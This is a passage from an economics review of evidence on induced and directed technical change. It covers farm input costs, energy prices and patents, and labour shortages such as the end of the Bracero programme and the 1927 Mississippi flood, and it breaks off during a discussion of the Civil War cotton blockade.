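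Thirtle, Schimmelpfennig and Townsend (2002), in *Induced Innovation in United States Agriculture, 1880–1990*, used related methods on a much longer period and reached the opposite conclusion. Their model allows for a break in 1920 and separates substitution from technological change. They found that changes in relative prices and in research spending came before changes in the bias of technology and helped predict them. Hicks's account requires this order, but something else could have driven both sets of changes, and they present induced innovation as only one influence among others.

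Then in 2009 Liu and Shumway tested the hypothesis on state data in three ways: with time-series tests, a directly estimated model, and a method that assumes no particular production function. They found little support with any of them. Changing the statistical technique was evidently not enough to produce support for the hypothesis, but all three approaches left out the cost of research.

### What it costs to save each input

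Tests of induced innovation that ignore research costs are suspect whether they confirm or reject the hypothesis. If labour-saving machines become easier to design in the same decades that wages rise, farms use less labour per machine, and researchers using such a test would attribute the whole decline to wages. If the machines instead become harder to design, the test may show no effect even though expensive labour did lead researchers to try to develop them.

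*Non-Neutral Marginal Innovation Costs, Omitted Variables, and Induced Innovation* (2020), by Lee, Cowan and Shumway, puts the missing cost into the equation. In simplified form, for inputs 1 and 2,

$$\ln\frac{x_1}{x_2} = b_0 + b_1\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} + b_2\ln\frac{w_1^e}{w_2^e} + b_3\ln\frac{c_1}{c_2}$$

The x terms are the quantities farmers use and the w terms are current prices, so $b_1$ captures substitution. The $w^e$ terms are the prices people would have expected when the research was done, and a negative $b_2$ counts as evidence of induced innovation. The c terms are the costs of improving each input by 1 per cent through research.

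Nobody has good data on c, the relative cost of research, so the study compares 48 states from 1960 to 2004 and removes the effects of whatever is constant within a state and whatever changes in all states together. This allows for saving labour to be harder than saving land, harder in Iowa than in Texas, and harder in one decade than another. It still assumes that relative research costs change at the same rate in every state.

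| Input pair | Prices expected five years earlier | Average of prices expected two to five years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | supports | supports |
| Capital and intermediate inputs | supports | supports |
| Labour and intermediate inputs | no clear effect | supports |
| Labour and land | supports | no clear effect |
| Capital and land | supports | no clear effect |
| Intermediate inputs and land | supports | no clear effect |

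Intermediate inputs include fertiliser and energy. The first two pairs also passed when the study used simpler assumptions about how people forecast prices, while the evidence for pairs involving land was weaker. This is more support than most earlier tests found, but the data are still quantities of inputs, so a farmer who takes five years to replace old equipment after wages rise would produce the same negative $b_2$ as a scientist who designs a new machine. Five years is also short for farm research, which can take decades to have its full effect on productivity.

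In 2015, the three economists had studied invention more directly by examining what public research stations spent on projects to save land, labour, fertiliser and energy. They tested whether states put more of their research money into saving an input when it was relatively expensive there. Just over half of their equations supported this. When they dropped some assumptions about how research works, support fell to 60 of 390 equations. Chance alone would produce about 20, but this comparison is rough because the equations reuse the same data.

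The best-supported pairs were fertiliser with labour and fertiliser with energy, and there was no support for labour with land. Land may be a bad test case, because a hectare usually costs more because it grows more, and a high price need not mean that farmers in that state are keener to save land. Research spending also measures only effort, so these results don't show whether the projects produced anything useful.

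### New varieties for hotter fields

Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry (2023), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, measured invention more directly, by counting new crop varieties and patents. The scarce input in their study is suitable weather. Crops grow in different places and tolerate different amounts of heat, so the warming of the United States since the mid-twentieth century has harmed some much more than others. Farmers and seed companies did not cause those differences, which makes them better evidence than prices that may themselves reflect new technology.

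In theory, rising heat could increase or reduce research on a crop, because it makes heat-tolerant varieties more valuable but may shrink their market. Moscona and Sastry found that innovation shifted towards the crops with the greatest increase in damaging heat, and that the technologies most relevant to coping with the environment accounted for the shift. Because the study compares crops, it provides evidence about the direction of research but cannot establish whether the total increased.

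They also found that extreme heat did less damage to land values in counties whose crops had attracted more of the induced research. Combining this result with their model, they estimated that redirected innovation had offset about 20 per cent of the potential loss in American farmland values from damaging climate trends since 1960, and that it would offset 13 per cent of the damage projected by 2100.

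## Energy prices, regulation and patents

Most tests in farming had to infer invention from the land, labour and machinery that farmers used. Economists who study energy have more often measured invention directly, using patents or the features of products on sale. The oil shocks of the 1970s also gave them large price changes that new technology had not caused.

### Air conditioners and water heaters

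Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, tracked the air conditioners and water heaters on sale in the United States over several decades. Their data came from Sears catalogues for 1958 to 1993, according to *Fueling the innovative process*, a later study of car patents.

At any given time, an appliance that uses less energy usually costs more. Newell and colleagues estimated this trade-off and how it changed over time. Suppose a standard air conditioner costs $300 and one that uses 20 per cent less electricity costs $390, or 30 per cent more. If better manufacturing later cuts the prices to $200 and $260, both models are much cheaper but the efficient one still costs 30 per cent more, so innovation has been fast without favouring energy saving. If the prices fall to $200 and $220 instead, innovation has also shifted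 towards saving energy. Manufacturers can raise average efficiency without inventing anything, by dropping their least efficient models.

Technological change halved the combined cost of buying and running an air conditioner, and cut it by about a fifth for a water heater. The overall rate of innovation did not appear to depend on energy prices or regulation, but its direction responded to prices. When energy became more expensive, the extra cost of making an efficient model fell, and manufacturers changed which models they offered. Newell and colleagues attribute between a quarter and a half of the gain in new models' average efficiency since 1973 to rising energy prices. A sizeable part of the rest seems to have been what Hicks called autonomous.

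This study separates Hicks's two claims more cleanly than most, and it supports the claim about direction but not the one about amount. However, it covers only a few household products, and the share attributed to prices includes changes in the choice of models, so not all of it was invention. The response to prices became much stronger after the government required energy labels, presumably because buyers could then see which models would save them money.

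### What a patent count can show

A patent records what an invention does, who made it and when they applied. The US patent office sorts patents into more than 50,000 subclasses, so a researcher can pick out inventions in a field as narrow as reusing industrial waste heat. Inventors have good reason to apply early, so patent counts by application date follow research activity fairly closely. Because a patent must cover something new, the counts leave out ordinary substitution.

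The counts also have serious weaknesses. Most patents have little commercial value, and many patented inventions are never used. Firms in some industries prefer secrecy, and their willingness to patent changes over time. David Popp accounts for these changes by measuring each field's share of all American patents, as he explains in *Lessons From Patents* (Popp 2003). A change in patent law that affects every field equally then cancels out.

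However, a field's share of patents measures only the direction of invention. Successful domestic patent applications fell from about 55,000 in 1971 to 31,500 in 1985, so a field could have gained share in those years while producing fewer inventions.

Some patents may also cover old ideas. An early draft of Popp's main study, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 1999), found that patents for new sources of energy rose almost immediately when energy prices did. Popp suspected that inventors already knew how to build some of these devices and took the designs "off the shelf" once they became profitable, which is closer to adoption than to invention.

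### American energy patents after the oil shocks

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) uses American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 energy technologies. Patenting could respond suddenly to higher energy prices. For example, solar patents, counted by year of application, rose from 10 in 1972 to 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975.

To estimate the typical response, Popp assumed that inventors predict future energy prices from past ones and give recent years more weight. In his estimates, each year counts for 0.829 times as much as the year after it. If the price of energy rises and stays high, the elasticity of a field's patent share with respect to that price after n years is

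$$0.354\,\left(1 - 0.829^{\,n}\right)$$

A lasting 10 per cent rise in price therefore increases the share by about 0.6 per cent in the first year, 2.2 per cent after five years and 3.5 per cent in the long run. More than half the response occurs within five years, which is quick for research. The full effect is modest, since doubling energy prices would raise the share by only about 28 per cent.

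Energy prices alone do not explain the timing of patenting, which peaked in most of these fields in the late 1970s although prices kept rising until 1981. Popp proposed that inventors had used up many of the better ideas, and he tested this with citations. A patent has to list the earlier patents it builds on, so frequent citations suggest that an invention was useful to later inventors. He estimated how likely later patents were to cite those from each year, adjusting for the number of patents that could have cited them and for changes in citing habits.

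In most fields, newer patents were less likely to attract citations than older ones, which suggests diminishing returns. Inventors also patented more when recent inventions had given them more to build on. In the 1999 draft, whose estimates differ from the published ones, a typical year's change in the usefulness of existing knowledge altered patenting by 6.8 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for a typical change in energy prices.

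When Popp replaced the citation measure with a steady time trend, the estimated effect of prices became negative. He thinks this happened because high energy prices prompt a burst of research, which uses up the good ideas sooner and so hides the effect of the price. This explanation is plausible and resembles the objection that Kennedy's frontier ignored past choices. But it means that the finding of a positive price effect depends on how well citations measure the remaining research opportunities.

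### Clean and dirty cars

Popp's data cover one country, so another event in the 1970s could have affected both energy prices and patents. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) reduced this problem by comparing car-industry firms that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

They counted about 6,400 "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and about 18,700 "dirty" ones, for internal combustion engines. To exclude most worthless patents, they included only inventions protected in the United States, Europe and Japan.

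Carmakers sell in many countries, and fuel taxes differ by country. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated an average fuel price for each firm, weighting each country's price by the number of patents the firm had sought there and the size of the country's economy. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Japan, the American price would get two-thirds of the weight before the adjustment for size. The weights used patents from 1965 to 1985 and the study tested inventions from 1986 to 2005, so the later inventions could not have influenced the weights.

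In their working paper, Aghion and colleagues (2012) estimate that a firm facing 10 per cent higher fuel prices files about 10 per cent more clean patents. In a lecture, *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, co-author David Hémous (2024) reports that patents for engine technology that did not save fuel fell by about 8 per cent. "Grey" patents, for technology that makes ordinary engines more efficient, rose by less than 3 per cent, a statistically insignificant increase.

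Grey patents, which cover fuel efficiency, rose only a little in response to higher fuel prices. They should have risen most if inventors respond to expensive fuel by trying to get more out of each litre. The small response makes sense in Acemoglu's model if electric and petrol cars are substitutes, because inventors then save fuel mainly by improving electric cars. A study that counted only fuel-efficiency patents would have missed most of the effect. Hémous adds that high electricity prices discourage clean patents, which fits this explanation. The division between clean and grey patents isn't perfect, since the clean group includes hybrids, which still burn fuel.

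Firms also tended to continue in the field where they already held patents. A firm with 10 per cent more past dirty patents later filed 5.6 per cent more dirty patents but only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. A similar increase in past clean patents led to about 3 per cent more clean ones. A firm also filed 2.7 per cent more clean patents when other firms around its inventors had 10 per cent more of them, and 1.7 per cent fewer when those firms had 10 per cent more dirty patents. This is the state dependence in Acemoglu's models, and it favoured combustion engines because the industry started with far more knowledge about them.

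The study controls for anything that changed for all firms in the same year, so it can show that firms facing expensive fuel turned towards clean cars, but not that the industry as a whole invented more. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021), a review of more than 200 papers, cites work by Barbieri that is relevant to total invention. He found that the green vehicle patents induced by fuel prices came at the expense of patents for petrol vehicles.

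### How much the response varies

The table sets these estimates beside some others from the same review.

| Patents for | Place and period | Which price | Change in patents if the price is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven energy technologies (share of all patents) | United States, 1970–1994 | Energy | +3.5% |
| Fuel-saving car technology | United States, 1980–1999 | Petrol | +3.6% |
| Electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars | 80 countries, 1986–2005 | Road fuel | +9.7% |
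| Green technology in manufacturing | 18 rich countries, 1980–2009 | Industrial energy | +3.4% |
| Boilers, lighting and air conditioning | 9 European countries | Energy | +7% to +11.5% |

The manufacturing estimate comes from Ley, Stucki and Woerter, who used average energy prices over the previous five years. They also found that the ratio of green to other patents rose by 4.8 per cent, more than the number of green patents did. If the two estimates are comparable, other patents fell by about 1 per cent. Since other patents are far more numerous, the total may not have risen.

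The last row comes from a study by Noailly, who found no significant price effect for building technology as a whole, only for equipment that occupants can easily replace. Noailly's explanation is that the person who chooses the insulation or ventilation is often not the person who pays the energy bill. A high energy price then gives the builder little reason to want a better product, so inventors have little reason to develop one.

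Studies of China have produced conflicting results. Lin and Chen found that a 10 per cent rise in electricity prices increased renewable energy patents by 7.8 per cent, while He and colleagues found that higher prices reduced them, by as much as 8 per cent for solar power. Price regulation may be part of the reason, since regulated prices changed little and may reflect scarcity poorly.

If expensive energy encourages energy-saving inventions, cheap energy should discourage them. Patents for most low-carbon technologies rose steeply until about 2010 and then declined. In a model by Hémous and his co-authors, the American shale gas boom makes gas cheap, which moves research away from green electricity and towards fossil fuels. The timing of the decline roughly fits the model, but Grubb and colleagues found in their survey of the literature that economists had not settled on an explanation.

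### Efficiency standards and emission permits

Regulation can make an input expensive, or it can forbid wasteful products. American efficiency standards accounted for 24 per cent of the efficiency gain in room air conditioners between 1973 and 1993, and 68 per cent of the gain in water heaters, according to Grubb and colleagues, who cite the 1999 journal version of the study by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins. Standards also seem to have encouraged invention in buildings, where Noailly found that energy prices did not. When European building codes required 10 per cent better insulation, patents for energy efficiency in buildings rose by 3 per cent.

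For cars, the measured effect of standards depends on whether they were changing. Barbieri found that each 1 per cent cut in the European Union's planned limit on carbon dioxide emissions raised green vehicle patents by 0.56 per cent overall and by 1.39 per cent among firms based in the EU. American studies covering the 1980s and 1990s found that petrol prices mattered much more than fuel-economy rules. But those rules hardly changed in that period, so the studies could not have detected much effect.

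The form of a regulation can also affect what people invent. Popp compared two American policies on sulphur dioxide from coal power stations. Before 1990, most new stations had to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the gas. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because the rules did not reward a station for exceeding 90 per cent. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable permits, which made every extra tonne removed worth money. The number of scrubber patents fell, so a patent count alone would suggest that the new policy was worse for innovation. But new inventions now raised the share of sulphur removed, by 1.71 per cent a year.

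The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, puts a price on carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry. It covers only sites above a certain size, so Calel and Dechezleprêtre could compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. From 2005 to 2009, the system raised regulated firms' patent applications for climate technologies by 9.1 per cent. Their applications for other technologies rose by 0.8 per cent, so the firms apparently did not cut other research to fund the new work.

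This is some of the best evidence that a price can increase the amount of invention as well as redirect it, at least within the affected firms. The comparison can't show whether those firms hired researchers who would otherwise have invented elsewhere. It would also miss inventions by equipment makers that the system doesn't cover.

The permit price collapsed repeatedly in the early years because governments had issued too many permits, and Bel and Joseph found that the surplus reduced patenting. Interviews and case studies similarly show that regulated firms did more research, mostly on efficiency and on capturing carbon dioxide from existing plants, but few changed their strategy radically.

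### Tests of the Porter hypothesis

Porter's hypothesis has a weak version, that well-designed regulation induces innovation, and a strong version, that the innovation benefits regulated firms by more than their compliance costs.

The emissions trading results and Sterlacchini (2018) both support the weak version. Sterlacchini studied 19 rich countries from 1990 to 2013 and found that energy patents responded more clearly to the overall strictness of environmental policy than to individual measures. An older study of American industries by Jaffe and Palmer found mixed evidence. Where firms spent 10 per cent more on controlling pollution, they did about 1.5 per cent more research on it but did not file more patents.

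Patent counts cannot test the strong version, which is about profits and productivity. Popp's work on scrubbers comes closer because he estimated what the inventions were worth. The average scrubber patent saved the power industry about $6 million, compared with about $1.5 million of research spending per patent. That is an excellent return on research, but the savings came from making pollution control cheaper, and most power companies would not have bought scrubbers without regulation. The estimate therefore doesn't show that regulation left the companies better off.

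Innovation prompted by regulation can also displace other innovation. Stucki and colleagues studied firms in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and found that those facing energy taxes invested more in making their own processes efficient. But they were less likely to develop energy-saving products to sell, probably because the process work used up money and staff. This second effect was smaller in firms with more money or more advanced technology.

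### From patents to energy saved

Grubb and colleagues conclude that higher energy prices, carbon prices and policies that create a market for a technology nearly always increase patenting. They also conclude that innovation in one direction leads to more in the same direction, as it did in cars. But they found only three statistical studies of how energy and carbon prices affect a technology's cost or performance, compared with 27 of how they affect patents.

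A separate group of studies measures outcomes by plotting the cost of a technology against the total amount ever installed. For almost every technology, costs fall as the total rises. The plots alone cannot establish that installation lowers costs, because people also install more of a technology when it becomes cheaper. Grubb and colleagues judge from several kinds of evidence that the main effect runs from installation to cost.

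The cost of a technology can fall without an increase in patents. Kim and colleagues found that carbon taxes in 16 rich countries reduced the cost of installing wind and solar power but had no significant effect on patents for either technology. Some of the reduction evidently came from cheaper methods of manufacturing and construction, which firms may not patent.

In *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001), Popp matched energy patents to the 13 energy-intensive industries that used them and estimated how much energy each industry's stock of patents saved. He concluded that when energy prices rise, about two-thirds of the fall in energy use comes from substitution and one-third from induced innovation. The median patent saved about $14.5 million of energy in the long run. Because these industries use a lot of energy, patents may save less in other industries.

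A large improvement in technology can also leave energy use almost unchanged. Knittel estimated that American cars and light trucks would have become about 60 per cent more fuel-efficient between 1980 and 2006 if their weight and power had stayed the same, and he identified petrol prices as the main cause. But manufacturers used most of the improvement to build heavier and more powerful cars. Between 1980 and 2004, the fuel efficiency of passenger cars rose by only 6.5 per cent, while their horsepower rose by 80 per cent.

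## Natural experiments: scarce labour

Wages are harder to use as evidence than oil prices, because inventions can change wages. A machine that makes workers more productive can raise their pay, so if wages and mechanisation rise together for fifty years, mechanisation may have raised wages rather than the reverse. As with the farm data, other trends could also have caused both.

A sudden fall in the number of workers avoids most of these problems if its cause, such as a change in immigration law or a flood, had nothing to do with technology, and if it affected some crops, towns or industries more than others. Economists can compare the change in invention where many workers left with the change where few did. Suppose lettuce growers lose many workers and tobacco growers lose few. If patents for harvesting lettuce double while patents for harvesting tobacco rise by a quarter, a general increase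 in patenting could explain a rise of a quarter in the lettuce patents, but not the rest. The method fails only if something else affects the lettuce growers at the same time.

### The end of the Bracero programme

Between 1942 and 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed Mexican labourers, known as braceros, to do seasonal work on American farms. At its height the programme supplied almost half a million workers a year. In 1962 the Kennedy administration raised the wage that farmers had to pay braceros, which made hiring them much less attractive, and the programme ended on the last day of 1964. Its opponents expected American farm workers to find more work at better pay as a result.

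Farm wages rose in 1965, and Labor Secretary Willard Wirtz took this as evidence of success. But Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) point out in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* that wages also rose in dozens of states that had no braceros. They gathered employment records from government archives and compared states by how heavily they had relied on the programme. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in 1955, and about a third on average. After 1964, wages in those six states rose no faster than elsewhere, and farms there did not hire more American workers.

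Clemens and colleagues calculated how much wages should have risen in a state that lost 30 per cent of its seasonal workers. The rise should have been about 12 per cent if farms could change nothing else, and about 3 per cent if they could buy more equipment but had to keep the same methods and crops. The data are inconsistent with both predictions but consistent with a third, in which farms switch to methods and crops that need less labour and wages do not rise at all.

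Tomato picking employed more braceros than any other job. Machines that roughly doubled each worker's harvest had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers used them. When the programme ended, Californian growers adopted them very quickly, while growers in Ohio, which the change barely affected, did not. The loss of braceros also seems to have sped up the mechanisation of cotton picking and of thinning and weeding sugar beet, though the data on beet stop after one year.

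The tomato harvester already existed, so its spread is evidence about adoption. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, used the same event to study invention. The study covers 16 crops. In 1964, foreign workers made up between 2 per cent (tobacco) and 55 per cent (lettuce) of these crops' seasonal labour. San assigned American patents for harvesting and mowing technology to the first crop mentioned in their text, which gave 2,563 patents for 1948 to 1985.

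Before 1965, patenting followed the same trend for crops that relied more on foreign labour as for the others. Afterwards, each additional percentage point of foreign labour was associated with 3.3 per cent more patents a year. A crop whose foreign share was one standard deviation (about 16 points) higher gained nearly three patents a year, compared with an earlier average of about four per crop. The effect was 2.3 per cent per point when San gave more weight to frequently cited patents.

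Growers did not choose at random whether to hire braceros, so the exposed crops might have been due for mechanisation anyway. San found no significant relationship between a crop's foreign share and its yield, labour productivity or market size. Crops that shared a lot of technology, judging by how often the same patents mentioned them, did not have similar foreign shares either. When San predicted each crop's exposure from how close to Mexico it grew and how many people of Mexican origin had lived in those counties in 1940, the estimated effect was larger, at about 4.5 per cent per point. With only 16 crops, the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction was the same in every check.

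The new patents were mostly for the tasks that had needed the most workers. Harvesting took about half of all labour on these crops, and patents for it rose by about 3 per cent per point of exposure. The estimate for cultivation, which took about a quarter of the labour, was 0.9 per cent, and the estimate for working the soil was slightly negative. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

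Unlike most studies of patents, this one also gives evidence on the amount of invention. Patenting for the least exposed crops hardly changed after 1964, so inventors do not seem to have shifted effort away from those crops. They may still have shifted it away from work outside farming.

The two Bracero studies together show that inventors responded to the loss of workers even though farm wages in the exposed states did not rise relative to wages elsewhere. This is a puzzle for Hicks's mechanism, which starts with a rise in wages. Clemens and colleagues' explanation is that some farms were already using machines while others used hand labour, at about the same cost. When workers left, more farms switched to machines, which kept wages from rising but still gave makers of harvesting equipment more customers. A test for inventions that follow wage rises would have missed this case.

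### Workers who left and workers who arrived

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. White planters there depended on low-paid black labourers and sharecroppers. Many of these workers spent the following months in refugee camps controlled by planters, who forced them to work and tried to stop them leaving. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares flooded counties with similar unflooded ones in a sample of 163 counties in four states. By 1930, the black share of the population had fallen by about 14 per cent in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover in the following decades. Total population hardly changed because white people moved in, but the cheapest labour became scarce.

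Farms in the flooded counties then bought more machinery. Their equipment was worth about the same as elsewhere in 1930, but 46 to 81 per cent more by 1940, depending on which other differences between counties the estimate controls for. Tractors also spread faster, but were still so rare in 1940 that the flooded counties had only about 4 more per 100 farms.

The gap between flooded and other counties opened only after 1930 and was wider still in 1970. If it had come from farmers replacing equipment destroyed by the flood with newer models, it would have appeared early and faded as other counties replaced their own equipment. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at counties near other large Southern rivers, which had not flooded, and found no similar change. Like the tomato harvesters, the tractors already existed. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood affected too small an area to make new inventions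 worthwhile. By contrast, when the Bracero programme ended, growers of some crops lost workers across much of the country.

Immigration allows a test in the opposite direction, because it makes some kinds of labour more abundant. Lewis (2005), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, used surveys from 1988 and 1993, each covering around 10,000 American factories, on the use of 17 technologies such as robots and automated inspection. Immigrants tend to settle where earlier arrivals from the same part of the world live, so Lewis used these old settlement patterns to isolate workforce changes that local industry had not caused.

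Plants used about 6 of these technologies on average, and about 0.5 fewer where the relative supply of workers who had not finished high school was 10 percentage points higher. Some plants gave up technologies they had already installed. In the journal version, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (2011), Lewis reports that plants in high-immigration areas started with similar plans to automate to plants elsewhere, but then installed significantly less machinery per unit of output. This makes it less likely that those areas simply had firms with little interest in automation.

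*People and Machines* (Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, 2019) examines immigration to American counties between 1860 and 1930, using literacy as the measure of skill. Before about 1890, capital in manufacturing complemented both skilled and less skilled workers, but the less skilled more strongly, so an influx of unskilled workers would have made machinery more worth buying. This fits the earlier account of factories replacing skilled artisans. Lewis found the reverse in data from a century later, and this contrast means a result from one period cannot safely be applied to another.

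Emigration from Sweden comes closer to testing whether scarce labour leads to invention. In *Mass Migration and Technological Change*, Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022) studied the places that people left for the United States in the nineteenth century. People might have left because the local economy was already changing, so the study used growing-season frosts, which ruined harvests, combined with distance to a port, to predict emigration. A frost should have led to more emigration where the port was close. They found that emigration increased patenting in the places people left and made farming and industry there more capital-intensive. According to ITIF (2020), an American think tank, an early version of the study found that 10 per cent more emigration between 1867 and 1900 led to 6 per cent more patents between 1900 and 1914.

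Some of the details support Hicks's explanation. Karadja and Prawitz report in an earlier paper from the same project, *Mass Migration, Cheap Labor, and Innovation*, that the wages of unskilled farm workers rose. Uppsala University's *Economic effects of mass migration* (2022) reports that innovation rose more in the sectors that lost workers. It also reports that innovation responded to emigration from elsewhere in Sweden as well as from the inventor's own area, so inventors apparently had the national market in mind.

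There are two reasons to trust this result less than San's. First, Sweden was not the technological leader of its day, so more of its patents may have been local adaptations of foreign machines, a concern that San raises. Second, Karadja and Prawitz used a similar design in 2019 to study how emigration affected Swedish politics, and the economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom found that those results did not hold when he changed the control variables, the statistical tests or the measure of emigration, according to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022). His comment does not cover patents, but it is a reason to check the patent result independently.

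### Ageing workforces and automation patents

An ageing population makes labour scarce more gradually. Factories rely on young and middle-aged workers for manual production, and low birth rates eventually reduce the number of these workers relative to older people. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Demographics and Automation*, found that countries ageing faster adopted more robots and other automation technology. The same pattern appeared across local labour markets in the United States. Faster-ageing countries also produced more automation inventions, judging by their patents and exports.

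Countries that age quickly differ from others in many ways, and some might be good at engineering. If that were the explanation, we would expect them to lead in other kinds of machinery too, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of ageing on manual machine tools, non-automatic machines or computers. The response was also strongest in industries that relied most on middle-aged workers and had the most opportunities to automate. These patterns strengthen the case that ageing is the cause, although a sudden change in the law would provide stronger evidence.

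Dechezleprêtre, Hémous, Olsen and Zanella tested the effect of wages themselves. They compared machinery makers by the wages their customers paid in different countries, as the study of clean and dirty cars did with fuel prices. A company filed at least 2 per cent more automation patents when low-skilled wages in its markets rose by 1 per cent. Its other machinery patents did not respond in the same way. The response of automation patents to wages is much larger than the responses to energy prices, most of which were below 1 per cent.

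### How much output and land value recovered

The speed of these responses depended on whether a suitable machine was ready. Californian growers could buy tomato harvesters at once. In San's data, patenting rose as soon as the Bracero programme ended and peaked within three or four years. San infers that some inventors already had nearly finished designs and only needed a reason to complete or patent them, much as Popp suspected of energy inventors in the 1970s. But patenting stayed high for at least 15 to 20 years, which those designs alone could hardly explain. In the flooded counties, mechanisation took decades, partly because a practical cotton picker was not widely available until the 1940s and 1950s.

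Whether output recovered also depended on the machines. Clemens and colleagues compared production in states that had relied on braceros with production elsewhere.

| Crop | Machine available in 1964? | Output in exposed states relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes, cotton | Yes | Small, brief fall |
| Sugar beet | Yes, but it needed suitable seed | Larger and longer fall |
| Asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers | No | Large, lasting fall |

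Citrus fruit also lacked a machine, but its output began to fall in 1962, before the programme ended. Some production may have moved to other states, so national output probably fell by less than these comparisons suggest. Even so, a crop could attract many new patents without its output recovering. Lettuce, for example, was the most exposed crop in San's study, and the states that had grown it with bracero labour produced relatively less of it for years.

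Landowners did not benefit either. San found that farmland lost value permanently in the counties most exposed to the end of the programme, and concluded that innovation had not made up for the lost workers. Hornbeck and Naidu found no substantial immediate rise in land values in flooded counties, which suggests that planters did not expect to profit from mechanising. These findings count against the idea that scarcity pushes firms into improvements they should have made anyway. But land values do not reflect benefits to other people, such as cheaper food or ideas that inventors elsewhere could use.

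Harvest labour is an unusually favourable case for induced innovation, because a machine such as the tomato harvester can do the whole job of picking. According to Acemoglu's 2010 theorem, scarce labour should speed up invention of this kind. San notes that farming technology is probably more labour-saving than technology in other industries. By contrast, inventors can get more from each unit of fuel, raw materials or research compute, but they can rarely do without these inputs. A better engine still burns fuel, a better loom still needs thread, and a cleverer experiment still has to run on chips. The closest parallel among these studies is lettuce, which still needed human pickers after the braceros had gone.

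## Natural experiments: materials and equipment cut off

In 1860 the American South supplied 77 per cent of the raw cotton used by British spinning mills. The Civil War began the following April, and the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or went on short time. Mills turned to India, the only other large supplier, whose share of British cotton imports rose from 17 per cent in 1860 to 74 per cent in 1862.

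Hanlon (2015), in *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, used the blockade to test two predictions of directed technical change, one about what people invent and one about how those inventions affect prices. The episode is well suited to this test because British technology did not cause the shortage, the scale of the war surprised people, and the British government left the cotton market almost entirely alone.

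### Machines for Indian cotton

Indian cotton was hard to prepare for spinning. Its small seeds clung to the plant, and the main alternative to crude hand-operated machines for removing them was the American saw gin, which tended to cut up the already short fibres. The bales contained more leaf than American ones, along with dirt and salt water that middlemen had added to increase the weight. Three kinds of machine dealt with these problems. Gins remove the seeds, openers and scutchers loosen and clean the packed fibres, and carding machines remove dirt.

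Hanlon counted British patents from 1855 to 1876 for these three technologies and 19 others used in preparing and spinning cotton. During the war, patents for the three roughly tripled relative to the others. He repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible groups of three among the 22 technologies, and practically none showed so large an increase. Patents that their owners later paid to keep in force rose at least as much, though that estimate is less certain.

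The simplest changes came first. Patents for carding machines, which often altered one part of an existing machine, rose early in the war. Gin patents peaked in 1863 and 1864 and often described entirely new machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. It had made no gins before the war, and then went through four gin designs in about four years.

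Mills also wasted less Indian cotton. By Hanlon's rough estimate, they lost 22 per cent of its weight in 1862, but only 15.5 to 17.9 per cent by 1866–68. The loss for other cotton, mostly American, stayed near 10 per cent. Inventors thus responded to the shortage of American cotton by improving the substitute that had become abundant, rather than by making American cotton go further. Acemoglu's model predicts this when σ between the two inputs is above 1. Carmakers facing expensive fuel likewise turned more to electric and hybrid cars than to more fuel-efficient engines.

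The total number of patents for preparing and spinning cotton, the affected field, also rose during the war, while the number for weaving and finishing did not. The field may have drawn inventors from other work, however.

### The price of an abundant input

Energy studies usually treat price as the cause and invention as the effect, so they cannot test how invention affects prices. The blockade instead raised the supply of Indian cotton relative to American. With the old machines, this should have lowered Indian cotton's relative price. Under strong bias, inventions for Indian cotton would then have pushed that price above its pre-war level.

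Hanlon collected prices from *The Economist*. The price of Indian cotton relative to a comparable American grade fell sharply at first, reaching its lowest point in early 1862. It began to recover in October 1862, regained its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed at or above it until the mid-1870s. In several years of the late 1860s it was significantly higher than before the war.

Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more abundant relative to American cotton, but contemporaries thought both supplies were too small to justify much new machinery. Their prices relative to American cotton fell along with that of Indian cotton and then stayed low, except that the relative price of Egyptian cotton rose in 1865–67, when its harvests were poor. This makes it less likely that something else about the war raised the relative price of every substitute.

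In 1858, after the Indian Rebellion, Britain imported only 361,000 bales of Indian cotton, and the shortage raised its relative price. In 1866 Britain imported about 1,867,000 bales, but the relative price was similar to that in 1858.

In the basic model, strong bias requires σ above 2. The economist Douglas Irwin had estimated σ between Indian and American cotton at 1.96. Hanlon's own estimates were above 5.5, but he had too little data to make them precise. If the supply of Indian cotton rises tenfold relative to American cotton and σ is 1.96, the model predicts that its relative price first falls by 69 per cent, then recovers to 9 per cent below its starting level once technology has fully adjusted. With σ at 5.5, the relative price would end at more than 3,000 times its starting level. The actual recovery therefore suggests that σ was near 2, on the border of strong bias, although technology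 may not have had time to adjust fully.

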